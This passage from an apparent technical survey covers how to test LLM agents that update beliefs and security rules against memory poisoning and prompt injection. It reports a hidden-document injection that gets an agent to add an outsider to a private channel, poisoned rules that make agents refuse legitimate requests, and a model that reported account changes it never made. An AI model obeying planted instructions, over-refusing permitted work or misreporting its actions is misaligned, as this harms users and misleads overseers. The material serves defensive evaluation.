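*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) showed that an attacker can cause this deliberately. It studied SED, a defence in which one model judges whether an episode was harmful and then writes a rule to prevent it from happening again. The attacker hid an instruction in a document, telling the agent to add an outsider to a private chat channel. The agent obeyed and SED correctly recognised the harm, but the rule it wrote often treated adding people in general as dangerous.

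A single such episode made the agent complete fewer legitimate requests to add or invite people. Over ten runs with the model Nemotron, it completed all 50 of these requests before the episode and 18 afterwards. Its performance on unrelated tasks didn't change, and none of 60 attempts to repeat the original attack succeeded.

The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, ignored it, so SED had nothing to learn from. But over-broad rules can also arise without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes classed legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and those mistakes could produce such rules.

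Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. In the first, the model that writes the rule also sees a similar but legitimate request, so it can learn the difference. In the second, an automatic check generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind and tests whether the proposed rule would block them. The check also looks for a condition about who asked for the action. If the rule is too broad, the model gets up to two chances to narrow it, and each new version must still catch the original attack.

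In a separate set of runs, legitimate requests succeeded 52 percent of the time after the attack. The first remedy raised this to 82 percent and the second to 88 percent. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, the first remedy raised the rate from 44 to 72 percent and the second raised it to 60 percent, so neither remedy is clearly better. Both remedies still blocked the original attack. The agent still refused some legitimate requests even when its rule was correct, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

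A new security rule should therefore go through quarantine like any other change. Before adopting a rule about bank accounts, the purchasing agent can test it on the genuine changes that staff confirmed last year. If the rule would have blocked them, the agent should narrow it first. The rule also needs a link to the episode it came from, so staff can find and remove the rule if they later decide the episode was harmless.

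## Testing whether the agent both adapts and resists

An agent that never learns can do well on a test made only of attacks. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) tested assistants that learn their users' preferences, along with one that kept no memory of the user. No attack on the assistant without memory succeeded, but it also followed none of the users' real changes of mind.

Tests of freshness, which check whether an agent uses the latest facts, mislead in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues used one benchmark in which later facts simply replace earlier ones. The memory system Mem0 scored 76 percent on it, while the manager they trained to tell changes from attacks scored 28 percent. But on their poisoning test, Mem0 scored 2 percent and the manager scored 34 percent.

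### What tests of outdated beliefs measure

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact outdated without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work, and months later mentions a broken leg. The two remarks appear among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. The model answers three questions per scenario. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes it does ("since the user rides every day, plan the bike's maintenance"), and one asks for help that depends on the new fact, such as a travel plan for the week.

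Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model tested, got 55 percent right overall. The table separates remarks about the same fact, such as a new home address, from remarks that affect it indirectly, such as the broken leg.

| Question | Same fact | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Asks for help that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

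Newer models may do better, but the test should still include requests that assume the old belief. For example, a purchasing agent could correctly answer that a supplier has changed banks and still pay the old account when asked to "pay this invoice to the usual account".

Most of the memory systems scored below 10 percent on STALE, often because they kept old and new records side by side. A prototype that decides which old records to retire when new evidence arrives raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 9 to 68 percent. But STALE doesn't include an attacker, so we don't know whether a planted remark could make the prototype retire a true record just as easily.

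*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests models on 2,400 simulated user histories of 10 to 50 sessions, covering health, politics, personal values and products. After each session, the model estimates the user's opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The most useful of the paper's four measures is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the estimate moved noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. An agent that always updates scores zero, as does one that never updates. When the models could look up earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small model LLaMA-3 8B 0.19.

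Myakala and colleagues also report that models good at following revisions are bad at resisting drift, by which they mean opinion change without new evidence. The scores support this only for the three best models. Among the other four, those that followed revisions better also resisted drift better. The drift formula is doubtful because it multiplies the model's movement by the user's true movement, which should be near zero in those sessions, so a model that moved a lot could still get a nearly perfect score. All seven models date from 2024, and the drift came from conversation rather than planted data.

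### The same claim, once real and once planted

A fairer test presents the same claim twice and changes only the evidence that the attacker can't write. For the bank account, the tester starts two copies of the agent with identical memories and sends both the same letter. For one copy, the supplier has changed accounts. If staff call the number on file, the supplier confirms the change, and the bank confirms who owns the new account. For the other copy, the supplier knows nothing about the letter. The agent passes only if it adopts the new account in the first case and keeps the old one in the second.

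Both copies receive the same ten oil price quotes each morning, and the average rises from 100 to 110. An unconnected wholesaler refuses one copy's order at 102 and accepts the other's.

An agent that always updates fails every pair, as does one that never updates. An agent that judges by the letter alone has the same chance p of accepting it in both copies, so it passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent. Hossain and colleagues proved a related limit for rules that look only at an item's channel and the age of the belief it contradicts:

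share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine claims refused ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the smallest total variation distance an attacker can achieve between planted and genuine claims on those two features. If the attacker can match both exactly, δ is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100 percent.

An agent that does better must be using other evidence, but that evidence may come from a flaw in the test, such as false letters that are all longer than genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues discarded generated examples whose correct treatment a program could predict from length, word overlap or similar cues.

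A test that includes lies but no matching genuine updates can hide an agent's failure to adapt. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) trained small language models on a stream of claims that included lies about facts the models had already learned and genuine updates to the same kinds of fact. A check that held back claims contradicting the model's beliefs stopped 77 percent of the lies, but also 75 percent of the updates.

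They then let a held-back claim through if a trusted source confirmed it. In simulations where every true claim had such a source, the model learned 98 percent of the updates instead of 24 percent, and lies fell from 33 to 18 per 1,000 claims learned. These gains depended on the attacker being unable to plant sources. When only half the claims had sources, an attacker who could forge sources for 30 percent of the lies about known facts raised the rate of lies from 23 to 65 per 1,000, compared with 41 for a simulated judge working alone.

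Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, ran a matched test on customer-support agents. A simulated user pressed for an account change, such as a new email address, with the same arguments whether or not the company had verified the user. Only a system message, which the user couldn't write, gave the verification result. Five of seven models never made a change for an unverified user, even though some of the five readily gave up correct answers to ordinary questions under pressure. A test of the purchasing agent should therefore include real payment tasks. It should also check the account table itself, because one model, Ministral 8B, reported changes it hadn't made.

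### Separating judgement from caution

In their question-answering test, Basta and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of genuine corrections that the agent accepts, F the share of false ones it accepts, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)].

Here d′ measures how well the agent tells genuine changes from false ones, and c measures how reluctant it is to accept either. Suppose an eager agent accepts 90 percent of genuine account changes and 40 percent of false ones, while a cautious agent accepts 60 and 10 percent. Both have d′ ≈ 1.5, so they discriminate equally well, but c is about −0.5 for the eager agent and +0.5 for the cautious one. A test made only of attacks would make the cautious agent look four times safer, although it is only less willing to accept changes of any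 kind.

Basta and colleagues found that telling models to revise only on verifiable evidence mostly changed how readily they gave in (c), and improved discrimination (d′) in only one of the seven. Citing a source that the models couldn't check made five of them readier to give in and four worse at discriminating. These figures depend partly on the questions, because the users were right about one set and wrong about another.

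### An attack during a real change

Korycki and Krawczyk observe that planted data can cancel an adaptation, so the test needs another arm in which a real change and an attack coincide. Suppose the market has been at 110 and falls back to 100, and the seller wants to hide the fall. If the seller's four feeds show 125 and the six honest ones show 100, the average stays at 110.

| Market | Average without an attack | Average with four feeds at 125 | Correct price estimate |
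|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Falls from 110 to 100 | 100 | 110 | 100 |

The correct estimate is the same in every case, but an agent that freezes its beliefs whenever it suspects an attack gets the estimate wrong in the last row. The row without a change or an attack is also needed to measure ordinary false alarms.

In the bank account test, the supplier's genuine notice and a fraudster's letter arrive in the same week. An agent that rejects both keeps paying a closed account. An agent that believes the newest letter may pay the fraudster if the fraudster's letter arrives second, so the tester should send the two in both orders.

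### What to report

| Measure | Oil price | Bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after a real change | Mornings until the agent uses the new price for large orders | Days until it pays into the new account |
| False alarms | Price changes adopted per 1,000 steady mornings | Account changes recorded when nobody sent a notice |
| Attack success by attacker's budget | Share of attacks that move the estimate by 5, with one to four captured feeds | Share of false accounts adopted after one letter, several messages, or a letter and a hijacked phone line |
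| Damage before detection | Dollars overpaid | Dollars sent to the fraudster |
| Genuine corrections refused | Share of real shifts not adopted within ten mornings | Share of genuine notices refused |
| Time to recover | Mornings until the estimate is within 2 of the market again | Days until the old account is back and no other record names the false one |

A test should report the share of missed changes alongside the average delay, because the average can leave out changes that the agent never adopted. The worst cases of damage matter as much as the average, since one large invoice can cost more than a year of overpriced oil.

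The test of recovery has to continue after staff remove the false record and the agent resumes learning. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on recovery at this stage or on repairing records derived from a false one. They point out that one success is enough to show that an attack works, but a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the false information could become active again. The tester can count how often the original record returns and, separately, how often later copies do, as Yang and colleagues did.

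### Plotting adaptation against resistance

Accepting valid corrections and resisting pressure don't combine well into one score. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) compared three training methods on 800 medical questions, using an overall score that combined both. The method with the best overall score, 90 percent, accepted only 60 percent of valid corrections. Another accepted 98 percent but scored 36 percent overall. The models had probably answered most of the questions correctly at first, so resisting pressure counted for more in the overall score.

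A plot keeps the two sides apart. The horizontal axis shows the share of genuine changes that the agent adopts, and the vertical axis the share of attacks it resists. An agent that never updates sits at the top left, and one that always updates at the bottom right. Changing the threshold moves an agent along a curve between these corners, while better discrimination moves the whole curve towards the top right. Hossain and colleagues drew such a plot for their assistants, using 132 genuine updates and 192 attacks. Some of its points are:

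| Memory | Genuine updates followed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Prefers the newest statements | 86% | 48% |
| Full history | 73% | 57% |
| Judges by channel only | 74% | 80% |
| CAPTURE, which also uses the user's history and can ask the user | 84% | 89% |

The full history does worse than the channel filter on both axes, so there is no reason to choose it. When two points are each better on one axis, the choice depends on how much each kind of error costs. Using the earlier figures, the chain receives ten genuine and five false account notices a year. The eager agent refuses one genuine notice and accepts two false ones, which costs about $100,000. The cautious agent's errors cost about $26,000, so it is better for accounts. For the oil price, with ten real rises for each planted one, the eager agent is better because the same acceptance rates would cost $900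 for it and $2,100 for the cautious agent.

### What current benchmarks cover

Several tests from 2026 include both real changes and attacks, but their sizes and attackers differ.

| Test | Real changes | Attacks | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 400 | None | – |
| Myakala and colleagues | 2,400 user histories | Conversational pressure only | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | 597 test questions | 47 | No |
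| Metales and Grabenheinrich | 500 | 424 lies about known facts | In one analysis |
| Hossain and colleagues | 132 | 192 | In a separate run |

Results can also vary a lot between models. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their training on two other small models, the scores under attack were 77 and 51 percent, compared with 34 percent for the first model. The scores on changed facts stayed between 27 and 29 percent for all three, so following changes remained harder than resisting attacks.

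Zhao et al. and Hossain et al. each tested changes and attacks separately. The OpenEvoShield experiment came closer to the combined arm because new attacks appeared while normal behaviour drifted, but it dealt with messages between agents rather than stored facts.

### How many attacks are enough

Suppose the agent resists all 300 attacks in a test. If each attack had a true success rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

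p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at most about 1 percent. For n attacks without a success, this limit is approximately 3/n. A single success in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

Small tests give much less certain estimates. Chu saw no use of withdrawn records in groups of 20 patients, but the 95 percent interval for each group reached 17 percent. Zhao and colleagues measured 34 percent on 47 attacked items, which is compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 48 percent. By contrast, Leong recorded no false detections in 2,520 runs without an attack, which puts the upper limit on the false detection rate at 0.15 percent.

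Whether 1 percent is low enough depends on the losses. With five false notices a year and $50,000 at stake each time, it allows an expected loss of up to $2,500 a year. Showing that the loss is below $100 a year would take about 7,500 attacks without a success. A tester can simulate that many letters, but staff can't make 7,500 phone calls, so the tester has to estimate the error rate of the calls separately.

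There are fewer genuine changes to test with than simulated attacks. The chain has 40 confirmed account changes on record, and an agent that accepts all of them could still be refusing up to 7 percent of genuine notices overall.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 attacks are independent and of the kind the agent will face. Thirty rewordings of each of ten letters may provide little more information than the ten letters alone, and with ten attacks the limit is 26 percent. Even 300 different letters would not test whether the agent resists an attacker who hijacks the supplier's phone.

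### Letting the attacker adapt

A real fraudster tailors an attack to the defense instead of picking one at random from the tester's collection. When Hossain and colleagues gave an attacker access to CAPTURE's weights, the attack success rate rose from 11.5 to 24.7 percent. That made CAPTURE slightly less secure than the simple channel filter, though it still followed more genuine updates. A test with fixed attacks would have ranked CAPTURE as the more secure of the two.

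Metales and Grabenheinrich found a similar effect with an attacker who tried out lies on a copy of the model and submitted only those that its check would let through. Only 23 percent of the lies qualified, but with one real language model as the judge, this screening raised the acceptance rate of submitted lies from 2.6 percent to 11.5 percent.

The testers playing the attacker should therefore get the agent's code, its thresholds and a copy to practise on. After practising, they should attack a fresh set of suppliers and dates, so that the result doesn't depend on quirks of the practice set. The report should state how many practice attempts they made, because an attacker who needs 10,000 tries is easier to stop than one who needs ten. If the designer changes the defence afterwards, the testers need to attack the new version too.

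In the matched pairs, the attackers may write anything except the deciding evidence. Louck included attackers who knew the defence and put convincing confirmations inside untrusted text, but the origin labels stopped them. A further run can also give the attackers control of the deciding evidence, such as by letting them answer the supplier's phone. The agent will probably fail, but the run will show how much money leaves before anyone notices.

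### Signals to watch in operation

After release, nobody labels each change as real or planted, so the designer has to rely on indirect signals.

| Signal | What a rise may mean | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | A more volatile market, a broken feed or an attacker testing the limits | A baseline that follows planted prices, or an inflated noise estimate |
| Share of updates from low-trust origins | New suppliers who write by email, or an attempt to plant records | The agent is losing origin labels when it rewrites text |
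| Refused corrections later found true | Thresholds that are too strict, or a world that changes faster than the hazard rate assumes | Better decisions, or staff who have stopped checking refusals |
| Movement from the frozen reference | Slow real drift or slow manipulation | A return to the old price, or someone has reset the reference |

Each signal needs an expected range. At the lower of the two CUSUM thresholds, the agent has a false suspicion about once every 34 mornings, so two or three in 90 mornings are normal. Eight or more would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time and would justify checking the feeds. A wrongly refused correction may look like any other fraud attempt, so staff need to follow up on refusals, for example by checking a random sample each month.

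General checks of the agent's knowledge are poor at detecting targeted lies, because a lie about one fact hardly affects the others. Metales and Grabenheinrich undid a round of training whenever the model got noticeably worse on a set of unrelated facts. With a judge that was right 70 percent of the time, the check undid 38 rounds per run, but lies still made up 14.7 percent of what the model learned, compared with 15.3 percent without the check. The purchasing agent's operators should therefore check the account numbers directly against the confirmed records every week.

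They can also send the agent an occasional test letter naming an account that the company owns, so that the company loses no money if the agent accepts it. At five letters a month, sending 300 would take five years, but a single accepted letter is enough to reveal a problem.
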